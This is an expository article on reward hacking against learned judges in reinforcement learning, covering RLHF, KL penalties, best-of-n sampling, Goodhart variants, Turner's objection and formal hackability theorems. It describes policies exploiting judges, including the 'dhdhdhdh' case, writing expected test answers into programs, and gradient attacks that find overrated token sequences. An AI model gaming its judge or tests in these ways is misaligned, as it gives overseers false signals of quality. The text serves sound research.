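# Reward hacking as a general property of learned judges under reinforcement learning

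## Learned judges in training, and the claim that search defeats them

Reward hacking happens when an AI system earns a high score in training without doing what its designers wanted the score to measure. It arises in reinforcement learning, where a system tries things, receives a score for each, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In a board game, the score can come straight from the rules, but nobody can write down rules for a helpful answer. Developers of language models therefore train a second model, called a *learned judge*, on examples of good and bad outputs and use it to score new ones.

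Many researchers believe that reinforcement learning against any learned judge will eventually find outputs that the judge badly overrates. Whether this is true of every learned judge depends partly on how the training works.

### From comparisons to a score

The standard way to train with a learned judge is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled it up to modern neural networks, using Atari games and simulated robots. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. The team asked for comparisons instead of scores because people give them more consistently. A neural network learned to predict these choices, and the game-playing system then trained on the network's predictions. Reinforcement learning can need thousands of hours of play, and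 the team used the network so that people had to judge less than 1% of it.

Turning choices into scores takes a formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs, the Bradley-Terry model sets the probability that a person prefers A to B at

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, while a lead of one point raises the chance to 73% and a lead of two points to 88%. Chess ratings similarly use the gap in Elo points to predict how often one player beats another. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. This procedure doesn't determine the score of an output unlike any that people compared, but the network still gives it one.

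In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the recipe to GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, and named the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote sample answers, which GPT-3 learned to imitate. Contractors then ranked four to nine outputs for each of some 33,000 prompts. The team split each ranking into pairs (a ranking of nine yields 36) and used them to train a *reward model*, a learned judge that reads a prompt and an output and returns one number. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to adjust the imitating model so that its outputs scored higher. The model being trained is called the *policy*, and for each prompt it defines a probability distribution over possible outputs.

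The judge in this arrangement predicted people's choices only roughly. Reward models that the team built to test generalization predicted the choices of the contractors who had supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, and the choices of other contractors 69.6% of the time. Much of the shortfall comes from disagreement among people rather than a bad fit, because contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

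Ouyang and colleagues also charged the policy for moving away from its starting point, in their words "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model". The people building these systems in 2022 plainly expected some trouble from the judge. The charge uses the *KL divergence*. To compute it, take the outputs y that the trained policy π produces and average log(π(y)/π₀(y)), where π₀ is the starting policy. The result, in units called nats, is zero if nothing has changed. Training then maximizes

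average score − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

with β setting the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, restate: the ideal policy gives each output a probability proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β). So the penalty makes unusual outputs expensive without ruling any of them out. With β at 0.5, a five-point lead in score multiplies an output's odds against a rival by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

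Human labels are slow to collect, and developers have replaced many of them with labels from models. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), researchers at Anthropic kept human comparisons for helpfulness but used multiple-choice questions to have a language model choose the less harmful of two replies. They trained the reward model on both sets of comparisons and left the rest of the pipeline the same. Other developers skip the reward model and have a language model, called an *LLM judge*, grade outputs directly, often using a rubric. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a method in which the rubric divides quality into explicit criteria, the judge assesses each one, and a formula combines the results into one reward. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the technical reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4,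 all large Chinese models, though the reports only partly document the practice.

Some mathematics and programming tasks can be checked exactly, for example by comparing the output with a known answer. This kind of checker is not a learned judge, but a policy can still exploit its gaps.

### Measuring how hard a search pushes

Reinforcement learning is one form of *search*, meaning any process that favours outputs because they score well. The simplest form involves no training at all. In *best-of-n sampling*, a program draws n outputs from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Researchers usually put the resulting KL divergence at

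log n − (n−1)/n

For n = 4 that is 1.39 − 0.75, or 0.64 nats. It is 1.84 nats for n = 16 and 5.91 for n = 1,000, so a large increase in sampling produces only a modest move.

Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is an upper bound, and it can be far too high. In their example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one of which scores better. Best-of-4 returns the better output 15 times in 16, and the true divergence is 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. As n increases, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, but the formula grows without limit. The bound is close to exact when each output is improbable and the same one is unlikely to appear twice in a batch, as is usual for long answers from a language model.

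Researchers use the divergence to compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning. The comparison is crude, because two policies equally far from the initial policy may have changed in different ways.

The *score* is the number the judge gives an output, and *true quality* is what the designers wanted that number to measure. An *exploit* is an output, or a type of output, that the judge scores well above its true quality. Reward hacking means gaining a high score through exploits instead of through true quality. *Overoptimization* is the stage of a search at which the score still rises while true quality falls. To detect that stage, an experimenter needs an independent measure of true quality. Experimenters often use a *gold judge*, which is a stronger model or an exact checker that stands in for true quality.

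### Karpathy's statement of the claim

In October 2025, in the podcast episode *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, why developers do not reward a model for each step of its reasoning instead of only for the final answer. Karpathy replied that many labs are trying to do this with LLM judges, but that the judges are the problem, because they have billions of parameters and are "gameable". He said a policy trained against such a judge is "almost guaranteed" to find adversarial examples, which are inputs on which a model goes badly wrong although a person would not. Training may work for ten or twenty steps, he said, but not for a hundred or a thousand.

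Karpathy supported this claim with a case from his own experience. A team was training a policy on mathematics problems, with an LLM judge marking the solutions. Training went well for a time, then the score suddenly became perfect. When the team read the solutions, they found that they began sensibly enough but broke down into "dhdhdhdh", and the judge gave that string full marks. According to Karpathy, nothing like this string had appeared in the judge's training, so its score was pure extrapolation.

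The obvious fix is to add the string to the judge's training data with a score of zero. Karpathy expected this to help only to a limited extent, because the new judge would have its own adversarial examples, and there is "an infinity" of them. He thought they would probably become harder to find after several rounds, but said he was not sure.

This account is a recollection, and it omits the name of the model, the number of steps and the number of runs in which nothing similar happened. It does show that a judge can fail completely on text that no person would accept. That failure was easy to catch, since anyone who read a page of the output would have stopped the run. A judge that overrated fluent but wrong proofs would have done more damage, because the team could have read the proofs and believed them too.

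### Where the idea comes from

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener imagined a learning machine in charge of a "push-button war". The machine would have to learn from war games, because humanity would be destroyed before there were enough real wars to train it. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing national survival. The war game plays the same role as a reward model, since both stand in for something impractical to sample directly. Wiener's general warning was that people must be sure of the purpose they give a machine *if* they cannot interfere once it has started, so it applies less strongly to a training run that people can halt and correct.

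Economists know the problem as Goodhart's law. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when authorities use them for control. The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Later writers have divided the law into several effects with different causes.

Dario Amodei and colleagues brought the idea into machine learning in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). Their example is an office-cleaning robot that normally uses bleach in proportion to the cleaning it does. A designer might therefore reward it for using bleach, and the robot might then pour bleach down the drain. They also thought that a learned reward function over a high-dimensional space is open to hacking if it takes absurdly high values along even one dimension. Still, they wrote only that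 reward hacking "may be a deep and general problem".

A real case followed within a year, when Christiano and colleagues found that gathering human comparisons only at the start of training produced a reward model that captured just part of the goal. On the video game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless volleys. The team addressed this by collecting comparisons throughout training. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) concluded from results like these that developers could in principle solve such problems by improving the reward model. Karpathy's claim that there are infinitely many adversarial examples directly contradicts this.

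Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) put the claim more strongly in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey from Fudan University, calling reward hacking "the inevitable consequence of optimization under information bottlenecks". They mean that any judge reduces many human concerns to a simple score, so very different outputs receive the same score, and a strong search will settle on whichever is easiest to produce. They apply the argument to human feedback, AI feedback and exact checkers.

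### Three versions of the claim

"May be general", "almost guaranteed" and "inevitable" are different strengths of claim, and they are not even about the same thing. At least three statements are in play:

(a) Every learned judge has exploits.

(b) Ordinary training finds them.

(c) The harm from finding them outweighs the gain in true quality.

Each claim presupposes the one above it but does not follow from it. Karpathy asserted all three in a few sentences, though he qualified the last because he thought a short training run might still help.

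Version (a) says that exploits exist for every learned judge. A researcher can test this on a particular judge by attacking it with any tool available, including methods that no policy in training could use, and one success confirms the claim for that judge. Showing that it holds for every judge takes a mathematical argument, however many attacks succeed. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves a theorem of roughly this type: if all possible policies are allowed, only trivial pairs of reward functions are safe from hacking. The theorem does not establish which of those policies a training run will reach.

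Version (b) is about whether the policy can reach the inputs that fool the judge. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* points out that an attacker of a neural network can usually construct any input, while a policy has to produce the bad input by acting in its environment, which for a language model means sampling it. Suppose the starting policy emits a certain exploit once in a million outputs. Best-of-1,000 will then find it on about one prompt in a thousand. Reinforcement learning can find it much more often if partial versions of the exploit already earn slightly more reward, because training makes those more common first. If they earn nothing extra, it may do no better than best-of-1,000. The relevant evidence therefore comes from training runs with normal settings, including the KL penalty, in which somebody examined the outputs. Uneventful runs count as much as spectacular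 ones, and anecdotes are a poor guide because people seldom describe runs in which nothing went wrong.

Version (c) makes a comparison that requires a measure of true quality independent of the judge. Evidence from the founding papers indicates that it does not hold for every amount of search. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and reinforcement learning against the reward model improved on imitation alone. Contractors who had supplied none of the training data had similar preferences. On the simulated robots, policies trained from 1,400 comparisons, which a program generated using the true reward, did slightly better on average than policies trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned score gave more credit for partial progress.

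To be defensible, (c) must specify how much search is too much. Experiments with gold judges address this directly by recording true quality as the search gets stronger and looking for the point where quality starts to fall. Karpathy's rule of thumb puts that point between 20 and 100 steps for an LLM judge. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* argues nearly the opposite, that the post-training of language models is robust to erroneous rewards.

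## The argument step by step, and where it can fail

The case for expecting search to defeat a learned judge rests on four premises. All are reasonable, but each leaves some room for a judge to withstand search.

The first step is that a judge fitted to finite data will be wrong somewhere. InstructGPT's contractors ranked fewer than 300,000 outputs, and countless scoring functions would fit those rankings equally well but score other outputs differently. Training settles on one of these functions, which is very unlikely to be right everywhere. The judge can err in either direction. If it underrates a good answer, the policy misses a chance to improve, but only an overrated answer can become an exploit.

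The next step in the argument concerns the size of the output space. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a language model has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, so even a tiny error rate leaves an enormous number of overrated ones. This number is weaker evidence than it seems, because a policy gives nearly all of these answers a negligible probability and a judge's errors share causes. For example, a judge that overrates long answers is wrong about a huge number of outputs, but correcting that one fault corrects them all.

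The third premise is that search selects on error as well as on quality. Define the error of a score by

score = true quality + error

A process that favours high scores will usually favour both high quality and high error, because each raises the score. An exception would be a judge that gave excellent answers less credit than they deserved. Its errors would be lowest where quality was highest, so selecting for high scores would not favour high errors.

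Finally, search moves the policy's outputs away from the data developers used to fit the judge. Those data came from earlier policies, so the judge's accuracy on them becomes a weaker guide to its accuracy on new outputs as training continues. How much weaker depends on how the outputs change, and the shift does no harm if they change only in ways the judge handles well.

The first two premises support the claim that every judge has exploits. The other two explain why search should favour exploits and why the judge should become less reliable during training. None of the four guarantees that an ordinary training run will find an exploit.

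### A worked example

Suppose that a policy produces three types of answer:

| Type | Share at the start | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.49 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Fair | 0.49 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Exploit | 0.02 | 0 | 1.0 |

To apply search, multiply each share by exp(β × score) and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. This is the exact solution to the penalized training problem, except that β here is the reciprocal of the penalty strength, so a larger β means a stronger search. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, models RLHF with the same kind of reweighting and shows that it can amplify errors in the learned reward. The three types then develop as follows:

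| β | Good | Fair | Exploit | Mean score | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.657 | 0.637 |
| 5 | 75% | 17% | 8% | 0.766 | 0.683 |
| 10 | 74% | 4% | 22% | 0.834 | 0.610 |
| 30 | 6% | 0% | 94% | 0.989 | 0.046 |

At first, search mainly replaces fair answers with good ones, and quality improves. By β = 10 few fair answers are left, so the score can keep rising only if exploits replace good answers. Mean quality peaks at about 0.684 near β = 4.6 and is below its starting value by β = 9. Best-of-n sampling has the same problem. Keeping the highest-scoring of 4 answers raises mean quality to 0.72, but keeping the highest-scoring of 16 lowers it to 0.58, because 28% of batches of 16 contain an exploit.

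This judge would look good in a test before training. Its scores correlate with quality at about 0.65, and it correctly orders 92% of pairs drawn from different types. The correlation is misleading because it describes only the starting policy. As β increases, the two averages change at these rates:

rate of change of mean score = Var(score)

rate of change of mean quality = Cov(quality, score)

The variance and covariance are those of the outputs the policy *currently* produces. A variance is never negative, so the score never falls. Quality rises only while the better answers among those outputs tend to score higher. At the start, 72% of the gain in score is a real gain in quality. That share reaches zero near β = 4.6, after which quality falls as the score rises.

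If the exploit in the example scored 0.8 instead of 1.0, it would never overtake the good answers, and mean quality would climb to about 0.77 and stay there. So an exploit does lasting damage only if it outscores the best honest work. Making the exploit rarer helps much less. Exploits overtake good answers at β = 16 when their share is 2%, and at about β = 66 when it is one in a million, so an exploit 20,000 times rarer needs only about four times the β. That result assumes a search that weighs every possible output exactly, which no real training run does.

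### Four ways for a measure to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of failure, only some of which can produce a collapse like this one. Answer length is a convenient example because longer answers are often better and a judge can easily learn to reward length.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. If a judge's scores equal quality plus random error, the highest-scoring answers tend to have errors in their favor. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most fundamental of the four, because no inexact measure can avoid it.

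*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes outputs into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. One cause is a model that is too simple, such as a straight line fitted to the early part of a curve. Another is a real change in the relationship, as when the wind blows harder than a gauge can register. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) applies the idea to answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, even though extra length adds nothing beyond some point.

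In *causal* Goodhart, the measure and the goal are correlated, but the intervention bypasses the reason for the correlation. For example, informative answers may be both longer and better, but a policy can pad its answers to make them longer without adding information. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skills, which weakens the correlation between their scores on two tests.

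*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second agent with goals of its own. In the standard story, which may not be true, British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people began to breed them. The equivalent here would be a policy that works out how its judge assigns scores and deliberately writes to score well.

The worked example is a case of extremal Goodhart. The score tracks quality perfectly up to 0.8, but every output that scores higher is nonsense. Gao and colleagues thought extremal effects also mainly caused the drop in quality in their experiments. They did not expect adversarial effects because they judged their models too weak to manipulate anything, and they warned that their results might not hold for stronger models.

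### Noise alone never makes quality fall

The regressional case is simple enough to solve. Let true quality Q have a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Let the score be S = Q + E, where the error E is normal, independent of Q, and has mean zero and variance τ².

To predict quality from score, write Q − μ = k(S − μ) + R, and choose k so that the remainder R is uncorrelated with S. The covariance of Q and S is σ², since the noise is independent of quality. The variance of S is σ² + τ². Therefore k = σ²/(σ² + τ²). For jointly normal variables, no correlation means independence, so R averages zero at every score, and

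E[Q | S = s] = μ + (s − μ) × σ²/(σ² + τ²)

If quality and noise have equal variance, k is one half. An output that scores four points above the mean then has, on average, a quality two points above the mean and two points below its score. Regressional Goodhart predicts this gap, which widens as scores rise.

But k is always positive, so a higher score always predicts higher quality. Reweighting by exp(β × score) raises mean quality to μ + βσ² and mean score to μ + β(σ² + τ²). Both increase linearly with β, without limit. A developer facing only this kind of error should search as hard as possible and expect quality to be lower than the score.

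Gao and colleagues proved this formula, along with a close approximation for small, bounded noise. In their experiments quality rose and then fell, so they concluded that either the noise had a different distribution from the one the formula assumes or another Goodhart effect was involved.

Selecting for a high score can fail just because the judge's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. With normal errors, an output with a very high score probably has fairly high quality and a fairly large error in its favour, since an extreme value of either is very improbable. With heavy-tailed errors, it more likely has ordinary quality and one enormous error. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a blog post, analyses errors that are independent of quality and have heavier tails than quality does. Average quality improves at first,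 but falls back towards its starting value as selection gets stronger. It does not fall below that value, because independent errors favour bad outputs no more than good ones.

So heavy tails can eliminate all the benefit of search, but they cannot explain a fall from 0.637 to 0.046. Such a fall requires errors that depend on quality, as in the worked example, where the most overrated answers are also the worst. One reader of the blog post objected that it is implausible for errors to be independent of quality. The reader gave the example of smiles on human-looking faces, which are ordinarily a sign of happy people but would not be in a world full of smiling replicas.

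Dependence between a judge's error and the quality of the output can cause trouble even when it makes the judge more accurate. In one case from the same discussion, quality is normal with variance 1. The judge's error is normal with variance 4 for outputs within one standard deviation of the mean, and zero for all others. If the error had variance 4 for every output, the quality of the selected outputs would keep increasing as selection got stronger. With the more accurate judge it stops increasing, because nearly all of the very highest scores belong to middling outputs with large positive errors.

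### The optimizer's curse and adversarial examples

Decision analysts call the regressional effect the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes it for people choosing among uncertain alternatives, and gives an example with three options, each truly worth zero. The estimates of their value are independent, right on average, and have a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three averages 0.85, so anyone who believes it will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. With 1,000 options the figure would be about 3.2. Choosing the option with the highest estimate does no harm here, because every option is worth the same.

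Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian correction, which adjusts each estimate for what the analyst knew beforehand. In the normal case above, this means multiplying each output's difference from the mean by k. This corrects the forecast but does little for training, because when k is the same for every output, the ranking doesn't change and the policy will favour the same outputs. The correction changes the ranking only if developers can estimate which outputs the judge scores least reliably, and those estimates can be wrong too. Alex Turner and Garrett Baker (2022), in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, cite the worry that a wide enough search will find flaws in the correction.

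Turner and Baker also stress that the curse comes in degrees. Someone choosing among three research projects may underrate the second because they were in a bad mood when they considered it, but that mistake is unlikely to be disastrous. Searching over every possible plan is much more dangerous, because those plans include the one that the evaluation overrates most.

Adversarial examples are errors of this extreme kind, but an attacker can find inputs that a policy would almost never sample. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) used a gradient-guided attack to find token sequences that score highly on Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. The best scored 2.24, compared with 0.33 for the ordinary output of the language model Llama 2-chat.

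Llama 2-chat would write that sequence with a probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A policy that used it 1% of the time would diverge from Llama 2-chat by 13.35 nats, more than twice the divergence of best-of-1,000, and would gain only two or three hundredths of a point in mean score. The attack found an input that Starling probably overrates, but a training run starting from Llama 2-chat is unlikely to find it by sampling. Other exploits of the same reward model could be much easier to find.

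The risk of exploitation also depends on how the vulnerable network is used. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research group FAR AI, a helper model is more likely to be exploited when it directly supplies the main system's training signal. The risk is lower when the main system's goal has little to do with the helper's output, as with a tool that only inspects the system's internals. A learned judge in reinforcement learning supplies the training signal directly, so by this standard its risk of exploitation is close to the highest possible.

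### Turner's objection

The most influential objection to reasoning from a judge's worst errors is Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). It argues that reward is a signal that changes a system after it has acted, and that people are mistaken to imagine the trained system as pursuing reward. Turner compares reward to a chisel because each reward shapes the system by strengthening whatever computations led to it. The finished policy is the sum of those changes.

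The mathematics of training gives this objection its force. Policy-gradient methods, the usual kind for language models, sample an output y, compare its score r(y) with a baseline b, and change the policy's parameters in proportion to

(r(y) − b) × ∇log π(y)

The second factor is the direction in parameter space that makes y more probable. Outputs that score above the baseline become more likely, and the rest become less likely. An output that the policy never samples contributes nothing, so the judge's score for it has no effect on training, however high it is.

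Some theorems guarantee that reinforcement learning converges on the policy with the highest reward. Turner replies that their conditions are unrealistic because they require the learner to explore everything. If the most rewarding thing were a drug on another continent, an algorithm that met the conditions would eventually have to travel there and take it. People learn from reward without making that trip, and a language model will sample only a minute fraction of the 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers.

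Suppose the exploit in the worked example has a probability of one in a million, and training samples 100,000 outputs before the policy has changed much. The chance that none of them is the exploit is about 90%. In that case, the run keeps replacing fair answers with good ones, even though the exact formula predicts that exploits will eventually take over.

On this view, a judge can be wrong about some outputs as long as it pushes in the right direction on the ones that actually occur. In a later essay, *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two*, Turner gives the example of a trainer who teaches a dog to stand on its hind legs by first rewarding it for lifting its front paws. The treats work even though nobody wants a dog that lifts its paws as often as possible. The essay also quotes the researcher Richard Ngo, who makes the similar point that an objective function shapes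 an AI system through the samples drawn from it, so developers should worry less about its extreme optima.

Turner accepts that exploits exist. The same essay states 95% confidence that objectives for real-world tasks will have adversarial inputs unrelated to what the designers meant to grade. Turner and Baker think this would be true even of a grader for planting flowers or moving a single strawberry, if a superintelligent system were searching for its errors. But Turner denies that the existence of such inputs shows what training will produce.

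### How far the objection reaches

A policy cannot learn from an exploit it never samples, so any argument that infers a trained policy's behaviour from the judge's global maximum alone is incomplete. But training can still reach a rare exploit if partial versions of it already raise the reward slightly.

If an exploit needs four features, and each appears independently in one answer in 30, all four appear together in only one answer in 810,000. Training can still make all four common if the judge rewards each feature on its own. The score only has to increase from where the policy already is, whether or not that leads to the judge's global maximum.

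The objection also doesn't rule out exploits that the starting policy produces regularly. At the original share of 2%, a run that samples 10,000 outputs will produce about 200 exploits before training encourages them. Karpathy's "dhdhdhdh" must have appeared in some sampled solution before training could reinforce it. Experiments with language-model judges have since found that sampling rates determine which exploit a policy learns. This fits Turner's account of the mechanism and shows that the mechanism can produce reward hacking.

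People still disagree about how closely training resembles plain selection on score. In the discussion of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, one participant proposed treating the two as equivalent until someone shows otherwise, because Gao and colleagues had found a similar relationship between score and quality for reinforcement learning and for best-of-n. Another participant objected to this default because gradient descent learns some behaviours more easily than others. That is true, but the bias helps only if honest work is easier to learn than the exploit. Padding answers, for example, may well be easier to learn than careful reasoning.

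### A process that searches and a model that searches

Much of the dispute comes from confusing two kinds of search. In the first, the training process searches by sampling outputs and reinforcing those that score well. The policy may contain no representation of the judge and no goal of getting a high score. In the second, the trained model itself searches by considering possible outputs and choosing the one it predicts the judge will rate highest.

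Turner and Baker's warning concerns only a model of the second kind, and they say it is not about training a network with a grader. Their example is a boy who cares only about making plans that his mother would rate as hard-working and well behaved. As he gets cleverer, he discovers that she gives higher ratings when he spends time near the gym teacher, whom she has a crush on. Eventually he looks for any strange act that would get an enormously high rating. A boy who cares about hard work itself has no reason to look for mistakes in her ratings.

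A training process can reinforce an exploit only after sampling it, but a model that plans can work out an exploit it has never tried, even one that no policy produced during training. For such a model, the judge's most extreme errors matter again, and a judge that was reliable throughout training might fail later.

Some algorithms do this kind of search by design. Turner later restricted the original essay's claim to policy-gradient methods that do not plan with a model of the world. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records a reply by the writer Gwern, who argues that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The two positions are partly compatible, since Turner accepts that the important factor is probably how much of a system's computation at runtime is search.

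Language models raise a further difficulty. The 2022 essay assumed that a system early in training would have no thoughts about reward, so reward could not reinforce them. But before reinforcement learning starts, a language model has already read about rewards, graders and AI systems that pursue reward. From the first batch, it can think about what the grader will reward, and if such thoughts lead to higher scores, training will strengthen them. Turner acknowledged in 2025 that RLHF "may well reinforce such thoughts".

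Turner later clarified the essay by distinguishing two meanings of "reward hacking", which correspond to the two kinds of search. Turner uses *specification gaming* for finding unintended ways to score well, such as writing the expected test answers into a program, and *reward optimization* for pursuing the reward signal for its own sake. Turner says that specification gaming is common in released models, that the essay never denied it, and that almost all the evidence so far is of this kind. The slogan "reward is not the optimization target" therefore doesn't rebut the claim that training finds a judge's exploits, although people often use it that way.

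It is often impossible to tell the two apart from behaviour alone. A model that mentions reward in its written reasoning may be pursuing it, or may be using the word loosely to mean doing well. Anthropic has produced a model that reward hacks, but it did so deliberately, so the result does not show how often ordinary training produces one. Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that standard training will not produce it spontaneously. A model would count against this prediction only if it interfered with the reward signal itself and, in more than 70% of clear choices, chose reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. A policy can learn to exploit its judge on every prompt without meeting either condition.

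## Theorems on when an imperfect reward can be optimized safely

Several theorems formalize parts of this argument. They can cover every judge at once, but only under assumptions about the judge's errors and how thoroughly the policy searches. Most use a *Markov decision process*, a model of a world in which a policy chooses actions, moves between states and collects reward. A language model answering a prompt fits this description if each possible answer counts as one action. Score and true quality are then two reward functions for the same world.

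### Hackable and unhackable rewards

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* uses a strict definition of safety. Let J(π) be the total reward that a policy π earns on average. A score and a true quality are *hackable* if some pair of policies, π and π′, satisfies

J_score(π′) > J_score(π) and J_quality(π′) < J_quality(π)

Two rewards, a score and the quality it is meant to measure, are *unhackable* if no switch from one policy π to another policy π′ raises the score and lowers quality. A policy can then raise its score in any way without losing quality.

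Some pairs of rewards are unhackable for uninteresting reasons. A *trivial* reward gives every policy the same value, so it never ranks two policies in the opposite order to another reward. *Equivalent* rewards rank all policies identically, so optimizing a score equivalent to true quality also optimizes true quality. The main theorem is that no other unhackable pairs exist if policies may choose their actions at random, so any useful but imperfect score is hackable.

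The proof relies on the fact that total reward is linear. Record how often a policy takes each action in each state, counting later steps for less. The policy's total reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. Each policy is therefore a point in a space with one coordinate for every state and action, and each reward function is an arrow in that space. (Ignore any part of an arrow along which no policy can move.) Let u and v be arrows of length one for score and quality, with an angle θ between them. A small step in the direction u − v has these effects:

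change in score ∝ 1 − cos θ

change in quality ∝ cos θ − 1

Unless θ is zero, the score rises and quality falls. If a policy gives every action some probability, a small enough step in any direction produces another policy.

Even a judge that ranks every answer correctly can fail this standard. Suppose three answers have qualities of 0, 1 and 2, and the judge scores them 0, 1 and 3. A policy that always gives the middle answer has a score of 1 and a quality of 1. A policy that gives the worst answer 60% of the time and the best answer 40% of the time has a higher average score, 1.2, but a lower average quality, 0.8. The pair is therefore hackable, even though maximizing the score produces the best answer every time. The exponential reweighting in the earlier worked example would also never lower quality in this case, because better answers always score higher.

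Narrowing the set of policies rarely helps. The theorem still holds for policies within a fixed distance of the highest possible score and for nearly deterministic policies, because both sets leave room for the step. The same reasoning applies to a limit on KL divergence from a starting policy that gives every answer some probability, because the policies within that limit also fill a volume.

### The cleaning robot

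The result changes if the number of policies is finite. The paper's example is a robot that chooses whether to clean each of three rooms, which gives it eight policies. The table compares what each room is worth to the owner with what it adds to the robot's score.

| True value of attic, bedroom, kitchen | Score for each | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | Unhackable |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Hackable: the attic alone outscores the bedroom and kitchen together |
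| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | Unhackable |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Hackable: the attic and bedroom together outscore the more valuable kitchen |

In the top row, the score ignores the kitchen. This is safe because a higher score means the robot cleaned at least one more scored room, and neglecting the kitchen loses at most one point. Roughly, a score can leave out details if together they matter no more than any single detail it includes.

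Randomness removes this protection. Suppose the robot always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time. Its score is 0.9 and its true value is 1.9. If it switches to always cleaning only the attic, the score rises to 1.0 and the true value falls to 1.0.

For any finite set of policies that do not all behave identically, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. The proof gradually rotates the true reward and stops when two policies tie, just before they would swap places in the ranking. This construction requires knowing the true reward, so it offers little help to developers who fit a judge to comparisons because they cannot write the true reward down.

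*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies an economic model to AI systems and reaches a stronger conclusion, that hacking is inevitable whenever an evaluation has fewer dimensions than the true objective. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom used the model in 1991 to prove that workers with several tasks shift their effort from those that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure. The paper's conclusion depends heavily on what "hacking" means. If the robot in the top row has limited time, it will neglect the kitchen, which is a real distortion, but raising its score never makes the house worse overall. It is easier to show that a judge distorts effort than that it does more harm than good.

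These theorems support only a weak form of the claim that every learned judge has exploits. The definition of hackability even includes behaviour that the judge *underrates*. The 2022 paper acknowledges that such cases are much less worrying, since a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. It also says hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

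### Why some assumption about errors is necessary

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves a limit on how well an agent can do without any assumptions about the errors in its reward. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reward. The robot might suspect a fault, but if any reward could be wrong, it can't tell whether the faulty one is the reward for standing in the shower or the reward for baking cakes.

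The proof pairs every possible world with one whose true rewards are reversed. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a true reward of r in one world becomes 1 − r in the other. The errors also change, so that the robot observes exactly the same rewards in both worlds and therefore behaves identically. Over t steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to t, so a policy that does well in one must do badly in the other. Every policy's worst-case *regret*, meaning its shortfall from the best policy, is therefore at least half the largest possible.

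Everitt and colleagues did not find the result surprising, because the theorem allows errors that leave the observed reward unrelated to the true reward. The result is also not an argument against search in particular, because it applies to every policy, including one that ignores the score and one that does nothing.

At the opposite extreme, a judge is safe under unlimited search if its score is within ε of true quality on every output. The highest-scoring output scores at least as high as the truly best one, and each score is off by at most ε, so the chosen output is at most 2ε worse than the best. Search therefore need not ruin an imperfect judge. But the bound requires small errors everywhere, including on text unlike anything in the training data. Everitt and colleagues considered this assumption and rejected it because all their examples violate it. The shower, for example, gives full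 reward for something worthless.

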